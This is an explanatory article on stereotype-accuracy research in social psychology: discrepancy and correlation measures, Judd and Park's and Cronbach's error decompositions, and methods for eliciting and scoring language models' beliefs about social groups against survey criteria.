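# Stereotype accuracy in language models: separating the kinds of error in judgements about social groups

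## Stereotypes as beliefs that can be checked

Stereotype accuracy is the degree to which beliefs about a social group match the group's measured characteristics. Social psychologists developed the idea to study people. They ask participants, for example, what share of engineers are women or how Democrats and Republicans answer a survey question, then compare the replies with official statistics or survey results. The same check works on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they also produce estimates about groups when asked.

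A person or model judging social groups can make several kinds of error at once, such as rating every group too high, favouring one group over another, exaggerating or understating the differences between groups, attributing a difference to the wrong group, or treating a group's members as more alike than they are. Calling the judgement "biased" doesn't specify which of these errors occurred. Research on people provides a method for distinguishing them and a human baseline for judging a model's errors.

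### What counts as a stereotype

In ordinary speech a stereotype is a false or unfair belief, and for much of the twentieth century psychologists defined the word similarly, as a rationalisation of prejudice or an exaggeration of a small "kernel of truth". Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, argue that such definitions fail. If every belief about a group were inaccurate, it would be wrong to believe that librarians and accountants differ in average income and also wrong to believe that they do not. If only the inaccurate beliefs counted as stereotypes, researchers would have to show that a belief was false before calling it one. They have rarely done so, which would leave psychology with few known stereotypes to study. Either definition makes stereotypes inaccurate before anyone has collected data.

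*Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) adopts a 1981 definition by the psychologists Ashmore and Del Boca, in which stereotypes are people's beliefs about groups and their individual members. These beliefs may be accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers call this the descriptive view and contrast it with a normative view, on which stereotypes are typically wrong and unjustified. *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (Stegenga, 2024) prefers the descriptive view partly on grounds of usage, since true generalisations about groups look and work just like false ones.

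The neutral definition does not settle any ethical question. An employer may know the exact share of men among nurses and still act unfairly by using that figure to choose between two applicants. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, a paper on beliefs about the gender make-up of occupations, notes in passing that accurate beliefs "are not necessarily benign". Only measurement can show whether a belief is accurate, which is a separate question from whether it is fair to act on it.

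### The three steps of an accuracy study

To study accuracy, researchers record a belief about a group and compare it with a criterion, the measured fact about that group. Jussim and colleagues list the usual kinds of criteria: government records such as a census, meta-analyses (which pool many studies of a group difference), and answers to well-tested questionnaires from representative samples.

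If any step of the check is left out, we cannot tell whether a stereotype is accurate. Psychologists sometimes cite a small measured difference between men and women as proof that gender stereotypes are wrong. Jussim and colleagues object that the difference cannot confirm or refute a belief nobody has recorded. People may already think the difference is small.

This method cannot check some beliefs. "I don't like the Dutch" describes a feeling, and "athletes should be role models" prescribes conduct, so neither has a criterion to be checked against, unlike "most Dutch people support legal marijuana", which a survey can test. Other beliefs are descriptive, but no one has measured the facts they concern.

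The belief and the criterion must also be at the same level, whether that is the group or the individual. Many critics since Gordon Allport in the 1950s have argued that stereotypes are inaccurate because no average fits every member of a group. Jussim (2019), in *What Constitutes Evidence of Stereotype Accuracy?*, agrees that no average does but denies that this makes the belief wrong. For example, the belief that surgeons work longer hours than librarians is about two populations, so a surgeon who works part-time is not evidence against it, but would be evidence against the belief that all surgeons work long hours.

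The first study to meet these standards appeared in 1978, about half a century after Walter Lippmann introduced the concept of the stereotype. Its lead author, Clark McCauley, then did nearly all the research on the subject until the end of the 1980s.

### Discrepancy and correlation

Researchers compare beliefs with criteria in two basic ways. A discrepancy is the believed value minus the criterion value, so zero is perfect accuracy, a positive number is an overestimate and a negative number is an underestimate. Correlational accuracy is how closely beliefs rise and fall with the criterion across several groups or attributes. The correlation, r, ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive linear relation).

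The two measures can give conflicting results. The invented figures below show the share of people in four occupations who work from home at least one day a week, as found by a survey and as estimated by two judges.

| Occupation | Criterion | Judge A | Discrepancy | Judge B | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians | 40% | 65% | +25 | 49% | +9 |
| Accountants | 44% | 69% | +25 | 47% | +3 |
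| Translators | 48% | 73% | +25 | 45% | −3 |
| Surveyors | 52% | 77% | +25 | 43% | −9 |

Judge A misses every figure by 25 percentage points but has a correlation of 1, because the estimates keep the occupations in the right order and the right distance apart. Judge B misses by an average of 6 points, ignoring signs, and never by more than 9, but puts the occupations in exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of −1. Judge B is therefore more useful for estimating the figure for one occupation, even though only judge A correctly identifies which occupation works from home most.

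The contradiction arises because adding a constant to all the estimates does not change the correlation. Stretching them does not change it either, so if a judge doubled every difference between the occupations, the correlation would still be 1. A discrepancy includes both errors without separating them, which is why Lee Cronbach in the 1950s, and Charles Judd and Bernadette Park in 1993, divided it into components.

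It also matters whose belief a study scores. A consensual stereotype is one that a group of people shares, and researchers usually measure it by the group's average answer. A personal stereotype is what one individual believes. If 30 students each estimate the four shares in the table, a researcher can correlate the class average with the criterion or compute a correlation for each student. The first method nearly always gives the higher figure, because overestimates and underestimates of the same item cancel out in the average. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, for example, participants estimated the proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. Their average estimates correlated .89 with the true proportions, but the correlation for individual estimates was .64, with the participants' own gender and education held constant.

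### How accurate people are

Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein propose cut-offs for both measures. They count a belief as accurate if it is within 10 percentage points of the criterion, or within 0.25 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) for attributes not measured in percentages. A belief that misses by up to 20 points or 0.50 SD is partly accurate, and one that misses by more is inaccurate. A correlation of .40 or more counts as accurate, .25 to .40 as moderately accurate, and less than .25 as inaccurate. By a standard conversion, a correlation of .40 corresponds to being right about 70% of the time on a two-way choice where guessing would give 50%.

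The review covers more than 50 studies. The table gives the percentage of correlations above .50, a demanding threshold, in studies whose criterion sample matched the group that people were judging.

| Kind of group judged | Consensual correlations above .50 | Personal correlations above .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | no data |
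| Other, such as occupations and college majors | 96% | 63% |

Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein call stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology, because only about 5% of all effects in the field exceed .50. This comparison favors consensual correlations, which are calculated from averages. Averaging removes much of the noise present in the individual data behind most effects in the field. The correlations in the personal column are a fairer test. They still show considerable accuracy, but they vary a great deal by subject, and for race fewer than one in five exceed .50.

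The reviewers found 34 studies of stereotypes about race, ethnicity and gender. In those that allowed discrepancies to be calculated, a plurality or majority of the consensual judgements met the cut-off for accuracy. When judgements fell outside the cut-off, they more often underestimated the real difference between groups than overestimated it.

Americans know which party leans which way on values, traits and policies, and their average estimates correlate well above .40 with what partisans report. But they overestimate the differences between the parties, typically by 0.50 SD or more, and the most extreme partisans exaggerate most. These political stereotypes are therefore accurate when measured by correlation but not by discrepancy. All the studies come from the United States, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

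Beliefs about national character, such as how conscientious or outgoing a country's people are, have shown the least accuracy. When researchers compared these beliefs with self-reports from thousands of people around the world on "Big Five" personality questionnaires, the correlations were close to zero. But a study that compared them with behaviour found high accuracy. The reviewers call this difference poorly understood. One possible explanation is that people rate themselves relative to their compatriots, which would hide real differences between countries. In that case, the low correlations would be at least partly due to the self-reports, not to inaccurate beliefs.

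A more recent and larger review, by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, covers 57 studies of gender stereotypes published between 1975 and 2021. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarises the results. Across 673 comparisons, people were right 85% of the time about whether men or women scored higher, compared with about 50% for guessing. Eagly and Hall also collected "sensitivity correlations", their name for correlational accuracy across attributes, which averaged .77 for consensual stereotypes and .54 for individuals. Accuracy fell somewhat when they removed direction from the calculation and looked only at size, so people are better at judging which sex scores higher than by how much.

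In that review, people underestimated the size of gender differences in occupations, cognitive abilities and academic performance, and overestimated it in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. An earlier pair of studies, *Perceived Versus Meta-Analytic Effect Sizes*, also found no uniform overestimation. The old view that stereotypes exaggerate is therefore right about American party politics and some gender differences, but wrong as a general rule. People can also get the direction of a difference wrong. *Tears or Fears?* describes university students who expected men to earn better grades than women in a set of "masculine" majors, when women in fact earned the better grades.

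### The dispute over these findings

Critics have attacked the cut-offs, the criteria and the kind of belief that the studies record.

The objection to cut-offs appears in a 2009 textbook that Martin (2016) quotes in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*: would a stereotype be accurate if it described 30% of a group, or 50%, or 75%? Martin replies that all of social science relies on such conventions, including the rule that a result counts as significant when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. A critic who rejects every convention for accuracy also has no basis for calling stereotypes inaccurate. This reply is sound, but the particular cut-offs are still open to question. A margin of 10 percentage points is strict for an attribute that half the group has and very loose for a rare one. Someone who estimates a 3% rate at 12% would count as accurate despite overestimating it fourfold.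 The textbook's problem mostly disappears when people state their beliefs as numbers, since someone who says 30% is accurate if the figure is 30%. Reporting the discrepancies themselves is safer than reporting only whether each belief counts as accurate.

The textbook's other objection is that objective criteria are hard to find, and the findings on national character support this. So does a pattern elsewhere in the review by Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, where accuracy tends to look lower in studies with haphazard criterion samples, such as students who happened to be taking an introductory course. A poor criterion can make an accurate belief look inaccurate. This weakens some findings of inaccuracy, but it is no reason to discard results based on a census.

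A related complaint is that people may know a group's average and still misjudge how much its members vary. Martin concedes that this complaint has more merit, and gives the example of someone who knows the average height of men but thinks nearly all men are within a thousandth of an inch of it. He replies that everyday stereotypes are about averages. Many psychologists would disagree, since several textbooks define stereotyping as ignoring the variation within a group. The tallies above cannot settle this disagreement because they score only averages and proportions.

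The deepest disagreement is over whether numerical estimates are stereotypes. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian distinguish statistical beliefs, which are about how many members of a category have a feature, from generic beliefs, which are about the category as a whole. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, and reject "books are paperbacks", though most books are. Whether a generic statement seems true depends only loosely on numbers, yet people who hear an unfamiliar one tend to assume that it holds for more than 90% of the category. Bian and Cimpian argue that stereotypes are mostly generic, which would make evidence about percentages irrelevant. If stereotypes are statistical, they may be accurate but matter less. In one experiment they cite, both kinds of belief predicted what people expected of an unfamiliar member of a category,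 but the effect of generic beliefs was 53% larger.

Jussim replied in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that Bian and Cimpian give no data on how many stereotypes are generic or on what people mean when they agree with a generic statement. Someone who agrees that Alaska is cold may not think every day there is cold. And if people had little grasp of the statistics, their estimates would bear almost no relation to the facts, but in the studies the two are related.

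The last argument refutes a stronger claim than the one Bian and Cimpian make. They accept that people can often report the right statistics, but doubt that people use them when judging someone. An accuracy study measures what people can report, not whether they use it in their judgements. Jussim is right, however, that agreement with a generic statement does not reveal a belief about numbers, so it cannot by itself show that a stereotype is inaccurate.

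Stegenga tries to reconcile the two sides by treating a generic statement as an ambiguous claim about probabilities. "Argentinians are good tango dancers" is false if it means that most Argentinians dance tango well, but true if it means that good tango dancers are more common in Argentina than elsewhere. People slip from the weaker reading to the stronger, and from a frequency to a supposed natural disposition of the group. Stegenga therefore regards a match with the statistics as only half of what would vindicate a stereotype. The other half is a claim about causes, which a comparison with census data cannot test.

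### Language models, personas and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. In this report, a model's "belief" about a group means a regularity in these outputs, whether or not the model has a mind.

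Researchers can elicit a model's stereotype of a group by asking for a direct estimate, such as the percentage of accountants who work from home. They can also use persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person with given demographic traits, such as a 60-year-old accountant from Ohio. They put a survey question to many such personas and compare the simulated answers with those of real people. The two methods can give different results, since a model may estimate the percentage correctly but still give the same answer for every accountant persona.

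The results of either method are hard to compare with the human figures. A model learns from many people's writing, which is one reason to compare it with the consensual correlation of .77 that Eagly and Hall found for gender. But averaging repeated answers from one model removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Errors built into the model remain, as they do in a single person, for whom the correlation was .54.

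Most tests of bias in models work differently. They use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that developers can compare models. In one common design, each item is a pair of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and the score is how often the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In another, each item is a short text followed by a question that the text leaves open. For example, a librarian and a salesman attend a party, and the model is asked which of them was quiet. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to know. Neither design needs a criterion in the psychologists' sense, because answers can be scored without data on how talkative librarians and salesmen are.

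## The components and their arithmetic

In the home-working example, judge A put every figure 25 points too high and judge B reversed the order of the occupations. An overall error score would show that judge A made larger errors, but not that the two judges made different kinds of error. Psychologists have two main ways of dividing such a score. Judd and Park sort errors by the type of attribute being judged, such as flattering or unflattering ones. Cronbach separates errors that affect all of a judge's estimates from those confined to particular targets or attributes.

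### Stereotypic, valence and dispersion inaccuracy

Judd and Park (1993), in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, distinguish three kinds of inaccuracy. In the formulas below, P is the percentage of a group that a judge believes to have an attribute, and A is the actual percentage. Both are averaged over all attributes of the type named.

- Stereotypic inaccuracy = (P stereotypic − P counterstereotypic) − (A stereotypic − A counterstereotypic)
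- Valence inaccuracy = (P good − P bad) − (A good − A bad)
- Dispersion inaccuracy = perceived spread − actual spread

A stereotypic attribute is one that people associate with the group, and a counterstereotypic attribute is one they associate with the comparison group. Stereotypic inaccuracy is positive when a judge sees the group as more like its stereotype than it is, and valence inaccuracy is positive when the judge sees the group too favorably. Dispersion inaccuracy is negative when the judge sees the group's members as more alike than they are.

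Someone who thinks that 80% of accountants are careful and 20% are adventurous sees a gap of 60 percentage points between the two attributes. That gap is strongly stereotypic, but it is inaccurate only if the real gap is different.

Because the first two formulas subtract one set of attributes from another, any constant overestimate cancels out. A judge who added 25 points to every percentage would score zero on both, so a researcher has to report level error separately.

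The formulas also need a suitable list of attributes. The invented figures below are for accountants, with actors as the comparison group. One judge admires accountants and the other exaggerates the stereotype of them.

| Attribute | Type | Actual | Admirer | Exaggerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with details | stereotypic, good | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Inflexible | stereotypic, bad | 40% | 30% | 50% |
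| Adventurous | counterstereotypic, good | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Disorganised | counterstereotypic, bad | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Both judges miss every figure by 10 points. The admirer has a valence inaccuracy of +20 and a stereotypic inaccuracy of zero, and the exaggerator's scores are swapped. If the researcher had asked only about carefulness and disorganisation, the two judges would have given identical answers and scored +20 on both formulas. Of those two attributes, the stereotypic one is good and the counterstereotypic one is bad, so nobody could tell favouritism from stereotyping. To separate them, a researcher needs attributes of all four types, so that valence and stereotypicality vary independently.

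In *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) looked for such attributes for a study of African American and White American students at the University of Colorado. They interviewed eight students from the two groups and kept 17 attributes, some traits and some attitudes, for which both groups agreed on whether the attribute was good or bad and which group it was typical of. Eight interviews is very few and the test of agreement was informal, but the estimates made by participants in the main study later differed in the expected direction.

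Labelling the attributes in advance also avoids a circular result. If researchers labelled an attribute stereotypic because the judges they were scoring had given it high estimates, they would be selecting overestimates, and stereotypic inaccuracy would look larger than it is.

### The full-accuracy design

In Judd and Park's full-accuracy design, members of two groups judge both groups on every attribute. Random samples from each group also rate themselves, and these self-ratings are the criterion. Judd, Ryan and Park had already used self-ratings this way in *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* (1991), where people overestimated how stereotypic the other group was.

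The design has two target groups because a discrepancy for one group is hard to interpret. A participant who says that 60% of accountants are inflexible, when the true figure is 40%, may have a low opinion of accountants or may just give high percentages for everything. If the same participant also overestimates inflexibility among actors by 20 points, the second explanation is more likely. Comparing the two discrepancies removes the effect of a general tendency to give high percentages.

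Comparing two groups can also remove some errors in the criterion. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, but if accountants and actors exaggerate by the same amount, the difference between them is unaffected. This does not hold if the two groups use the questionnaire differently, as may have happened in the studies of national character.

Having judges from both groups lets researchers test whether outsiders are less accurate than insiders. A language model belongs to neither group, so applying the design to a model keeps its two targets, its four types of attribute and its criterion, but researchers can't compare insiders with outsiders unless they use personas to imitate them.

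### Cronbach's four components

In the early 1950s, psychologists measured "empathy" by asking one person to predict how another would fill in a questionnaire, then adding up the errors. Cronbach showed that these totals mixed several unrelated abilities and habits. His analysis first appeared as a technical report, Cronbach (1954), *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, but it is usually dated 1955, when it came out as a journal article.

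Chowdry and Newcomb asked members of several groups what percentage of their own group would agree with various attitude statements. Leaders made smaller errors than other members. Cronbach objects that the leaders may have used the right part of the percentage scale more often, without knowing better than other members which statements their group favoured.

We can separate such possibilities by putting the discrepancies in a table with the targets as rows and the attributes as columns. The invented table below shows discrepancies for two occupations, in percentage points.

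| | Works from home | Belongs to a union | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians | +12 | +4 | +8 |
| Surveyors | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Column average | +7 | +3 | +5 |

Cronbach's components are:

- **Elevation**, the average discrepancy in the whole table, here +5. This is level error.
- **Differential elevation**, the amount by which each target's average departs from the overall average, here +3 for librarians and −3 for surveyors.
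- **Stereotype accuracy**, the amount by which each attribute's average departs from the overall average, here +2 for home working and −2 for union membership.
- **Differential accuracy**, whatever remains in each cell, here 2 points up or down.

The judge's error about librarians who work from home is the sum of the four components, 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12. The mean squared discrepancy across the four cells is the sum of the squared components, 25 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 42. Larger values mean larger errors, even for the two components with "accuracy" in their names.

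The name "stereotype accuracy" is also misleading because the component concerns the average profile of attributes across all the targets. It measures whether the judge knows that working from home is more common than union membership, not whether the judge knows how librarians differ from surveyors. Suppose the true figures are 40% and 30% for librarians, and 52% and 20% for surveyors. A judge who thinks the occupations are identical, and answers 46% and 25% for both, gets the average profile exactly right. That judge has no error in elevation or in Cronbach's stereotype accuracy, but misses every actual figure by 5 or 6 points. Nearly all of the error is in differential accuracy.

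The name "stereotype accuracy" made more sense for the studies Cronbach was analysing, where the targets were individual people. If those people all belong to one group, their average profile is the group's profile, and a judge's beliefs about it are a stereotype in the ordinary sense. When the targets are groups, beliefs about how the groups differ fall under differential elevation and differential accuracy instead.

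Cronbach then divides each component except elevation into the spread of the judge's estimates, the spread of the true values and the correlation between them. The report illustrates this with eight candidates for interviewing jobs, who interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers to eight questions. Judge 8's predictions had an excellent correlation of .92 with the average answers, but the judge still scored poorly on stereotype accuracy. The predictions had a standard deviation of .76, compared with .44 for the averages. The judge knew which questions would get high answers but greatly exaggerated the differences between questions.

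### Level, size and order

The same division works for any list of estimates with matching criterion values. Let p be the perceived value of an item and a the actual value. The mean squared error is the average of (p − a)² over the items. The average of any set of squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance (the standard deviation squared), so:

Mean squared error = (mean of p − mean of a)² + variance of (p − a)

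The variance of a difference depends on the two standard deviations and the correlation r:

Variance of (p − a) = (SD of p)² + (SD of a)² − 2 × r × (SD of p) × (SD of a)

Subtracting 2 × (SD of p) × (SD of a) from the right-hand side and adding it back turns the first part into a perfect square. The result is the identity:

**Mean squared error = (difference of means)² + (difference of SDs)² + 2 × (product of SDs) × (1 − r)**

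It holds exactly if the standard deviations use the number of items as the divisor. Many statistics programs use that number minus one by default.

The first term is error of level, the second is error in the size of the differences between items, and the third is error in their order. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, uses the older names level, scatter and shape. "Order" is slightly imprecise, because r also falls when a judge gets the order right but the relative spacing wrong. For example, if the true values are +20, +10, −10 and −20, estimates of +20, +1, −1 and −20 correlate with them at about .92.

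None of the terms can be negative, because the first two are squares and r cannot exceed 1. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) makes this point about the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of forecasts stated as probabilities. Errors of different kinds therefore cannot offset each other in the total. Every term must be close to zero if the total is, but a reader cannot tell from a large total alone which kind of error caused it.

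### Four models with similar scores

Suppose groups A and B differ on four attributes, and A's percentage minus B's is +20, +10, −10 and −20. These differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 15.8. Four hypothetical models estimate them. Model 1 doubles every difference, model 2 estimates every difference as zero, model 3 adds 16 points to each, and model 4 gives the correct values but swaps the middle two.

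| | Estimates | Level | Size | Order | Mean squared error | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +40, +20, −20, −40 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 | undefined |
| Model 3 | +36, +26, +6, −4 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 256 | 1 |
| Model 4 | +20, −10, +10, −20 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | .6 |

Model 1's estimates have a standard deviation of 31.6, which is 15.8 too large, and 15.8 squared is 250. Model 2's standard deviation is zero, which is 15.8 too small, so the squared difference is again 250. Model 3's level term is 16 squared, or 256. Model 4's order term is 2 × 15.8 × 15.8 × (1 − .6), or 200.

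Ranking the models by total error would put model 4 first, even though model 4 reverses two of the four differences. Model 3 reverses one, because adding 16 turns a difference of −10 into +6. Model 1 gets the direction of every difference right, but its total error is the same as that of model 2, whose estimates contain no information about how the groups differ.

Models 1 and 2 have identical entries for level, size and order because squaring removes the sign of the difference in standard deviations. To tell exaggeration from compression, a researcher has to compare the two standard deviations directly. Judd and Park's stereotypic inaccuracy keeps the sign. Suppose all four models have B's figures right, and people associate the first two attributes with A and the last two with B. Stereotypic inaccuracy is then +30 for model 1, −30 for model 2, zero for model 3 and −20 for model 4. But it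 does not separate size from order, since models 2 and 4 both make A too unlike its stereotype, for different reasons.

Squared error is also larger when a model exaggerates differences than when it compresses them by the same factor. Halving every difference would give a mean squared error of 62.5, a quarter of the error from doubling them.

For a judge with imperfect knowledge, some compression even reduces the total error. Cronbach gives the example of a teacher who estimates the IQs of a class and knows that IQ has a standard deviation of about 16. Spreading the estimates that widely is unwise unless the teacher is a perfect judge. The spread with the least error is r times the true standard deviation, where r is the correlation between the estimates and the true scores. If r is .40 and the estimates have the right mean, the best spread is 6.4, which gives a mean squared error of 215.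 Matching the true spread of 16 gives an error of 307, which is worse than the 256 the teacher would get by giving every pupil the average score.

Ordinary least-squares regression, which chooses predictions to minimise squared error, compresses them for the same reason. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) compares it with a method based on a score that has separate terms for the mean, the spread and the correlation, which hydrologists use to evaluate predictions of river flow. On the data used for fitting, both methods get the mean right and have the same correlation. The hydrologists' method also reproduces the true spread, but has a larger squared error. Compressed estimates can therefore come from caution under uncertainty, and do not prove that a judge thinks the groups are alike.

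In *Accuracy* (2019), a summary of a book chapter, Jussim finds Cronbach's and Judd and Park's schemes useful but denies that researchers must always divide accuracy into components. A simple correlation removes many of the response habits that worried Cronbach. His position is reasonable if the question is only whether a judge knows which attributes are more typical of which group. But models 1 and 3 both get a perfect correlation, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model exaggerates also needs the other components.

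### What the three terms leave out

The meaning of "level" depends on which numbers go into the identity. The example uses differences between two groups, so model 3's error is that it rates A too high relative to B on every attribute, which is differential elevation in Cronbach's scheme. If a model added 16 points to the correct figures for both groups, the differences would still be right and all three terms would be zero. To measure level error in the sense of a constant error across all groups and attributes, a researcher has to use the groups' own percentages rather than the differences.

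The wording of the attributes also affects how the error divides into components. "Works from home" and "does not work from home" carry the same information, but switching between them reverses the sign of the difference between the groups. Suppose a researcher rewords the last two attributes this way, so the true differences become +20, +10, +10 and +20. Model 4's estimates become +20, −10, −10 and +20. Its mean squared error is still 200, but the level and size terms are now 100 each, and the order term is zero because the correlation is 1. Model 1's error, which was entirely in the size term, becomes 225 for level and 25 for size.

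Budescu calls this dependence on the direction of the scales a clear weakness of correlations, and notes that Jacob Cohen devised an index in 1969 that avoids it. A simpler precaution is to choose the direction of every attribute before scoring and use the same wording for every model. Comparing several groups on one attribute avoids most of the problem, because rewording the attribute then reverses all the values together and leaves all three terms unchanged.

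Measuring valence requires labelling each attribute as good or bad, and the identity does not contain those labels. If Model 4's figures for B are right, it underestimates A's figure by 20 points on the second attribute and overestimates it by 20 points on the third. If the second attribute is bad and the third is good, both errors make A look better. If the labels are reversed, both errors make A look worse, and if both attributes are good, the errors cancel. The mean squared error is 200 in all three cases because it does not depend on the labels.

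The identity also does not measure variation within a group, because its standard deviations describe how much the values differ from one attribute to another. Detecting an error about how much a group's members vary, like the one about men's heights, requires a separate measure of perceived spread, such as the range Judd and colleagues obtained by asking where the highest and lowest members of a group would fall.

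### Correlations over few attributes

Even when the attributes are well chosen, a correlation based on only a few of them is unreliable. Model 4's correlation of .6 would count as accurate by the cut-off of .40 that Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein propose. But a model that assigned the same four numbers to the attributes at random would get a correlation of .6 or more in 5 of the 24 possible arrangements.

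If the attributes are a random sample from a larger set and the values are roughly normally distributed, the standard approximation gives the following 95% confidence intervals around an observed correlation of .6.

| Number of attributes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −.85 to .99 |
| 8 | −.18 to .92 |
| 60 | .41 to .74 |

Cronbach had eight judges and eight questions, and warned that correlations from so few cases "cannot be interpreted confidently". Asking a model the same four questions a thousand times does not solve the problem, because repetition gives no information about attributes the researcher left out.

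Correlations are also unstable when a model reports almost no differences. Model 2's correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the estimates, which is zero. Answers of +1, 0, 0 and −1 would give a correlation of .89, and answers of −1, 0, 0 and +1 would give −.89. Their mean squared errors would be 230.5 and 270.5, both close to model 2's 250. In all three cases the main fault is that the estimated differences are far too small, which the correlation alone would not show.

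## Obtaining a model's belief and a criterion

All of these calculations require two sets of numbers, the believed values and the actual ones. Researchers get people's believed values by asking them. There are four common ways to get a language model's believed values, and they can give different figures for the same model and group.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can reveal | What it misses |
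|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | A question about a group | A percentage or a mean | Level, valence, size and order | Spread within the group, unless the model gives a whole distribution |
| Next-word probabilities | A survey question with lettered options | A probability for each letter | The same, plus spread, if the probabilities match real frequencies | Any belief that the probabilities distort |
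| Persona prompting | A survey question and a simulated person's traits | One answer per simulated person | The same, plus spread | What the model would predict about the group if asked |
| Coding of free text | A request for traits, stories or profiles | Counts of words or attributes | Valence, and which attributes the model mentions | Level and size, unless each text describes one person |

### The four methods in practice

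Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models and collected direct estimates from all but the three smallest. Each prompt described a population, quoted a survey question with its answer options, and asked for "the percentage of that group who chose each option in the actual survey". This wording specifies the criterion, so the model is asked for the same quantity that the researcher compares its answer with.

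To use next-word probabilities, a researcher ignores the written reply and reads the probability that the model assigned to "A", "B" and so on. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each letter, although they look like a distribution of opinion when rescaled to add up to 1. Some models favour a letter because of its position, so Bang and colleagues averaged the probabilities over two orders of the options when they used this method for the three smallest models. The probabilities can also be far too extreme, since real groups are rarely close to unanimous. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above .999 in 88% of cases.

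*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) illustrates persona prompting with questions from the European Social Survey. Each prompt contains a description of a person, one question, the answer options and an instruction to return only the chosen option. A program matches the reply to the survey's codes and treats unmatched replies as missing. A group's distribution is the share of its personas that chose each option. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes an alternative, in which each persona states a probability for every option and the researcher averages these probabilities across the group's personas.

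For free text, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models to list 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories, then sorted the replies with dictionaries. About 21% of ChatGPT's characteristics concerned ability and 17% morality. These figures show what a model writes about, not how common it judges a trait to be. Nicolas and Caliskan illustrate the difference with people. Americans rate nurses and doctors similarly high on both warmth and competence, but in free descriptions they write mostly about nurses' warmth and doctors' competence.

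Counts from free text can be compared with a criterion if each text describes one invented person. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of individuals, counted how many profiles for each group had a given religion or political affiliation, and compared the proportions with real-world figures.

### Answering as a member and predicting what members say

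*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) distinguishes first-order responses, which are a respondent's own, from second-order responses, which are predictions of how members of a group would respond. In Judd and Park's design, the criterion is first-order, because group members rate themselves, and the belief is second-order, as is a direct estimate from a model. But a persona's answer imitates a first-order response, so a persona study tests how well the model can reproduce the criterion data. Calling its errors inaccurate stereotypes is an interpretation, because nobody has prompted the model to estimate the group's responses.

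A model's answers when it is told it belongs to a group can differ widely from its predictions of that group's answers. Zhao and colleagues showed abstract art to two small models, which gave similar interpretations whichever group they were told they belonged to, but predicted very different interpretations for those groups.

Many prompts mix the two. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, told models to act as a political scientist predicting the answer of a person with certain traits, which is a second-order question about an individual. Lutz and colleagues compared "You are a…" with "Think of a…" on 100 survey questions. For OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched the survey best, both wordings gave an average distance of .14 from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match and random answers score .25. The wording therefore mattered little for these survey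 answers, although neither prompt asked for a percentage of the whole group. Presenting explicit group labels as an interview, in which the persona has already answered questions about its race and gender, reduced the distance to .12.

### How the method changes the result

The wording of the group label can have much larger effects. Wang and colleagues indicated gender with either an explicit label or a first name. With names, the model Command R+ made 24.6% of men and 4.4% of women conservative, a difference of 20 points. With explicit labels, the figures were 70% and 18%, a difference of 52 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 26% of Baby Boomers conservative when only a name suggested their age, and 90% when the prompt stated their generation. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different gaps between groups if one used names and the other used explicit labels.

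The label's position in the prompt may also matter. Lutz and colleagues always put it in the user's message, the most common choice in earlier work. They expect models to stay in role more often if the label is in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but they did not compare the two placements.

Strong current models are less sensitive to how the instruction is worded when they are asked for direct estimates. When Bang and colleagues reworded their instruction, the errors of Claude Fable 5.2 under the two wordings correlated .94, compared with .82 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

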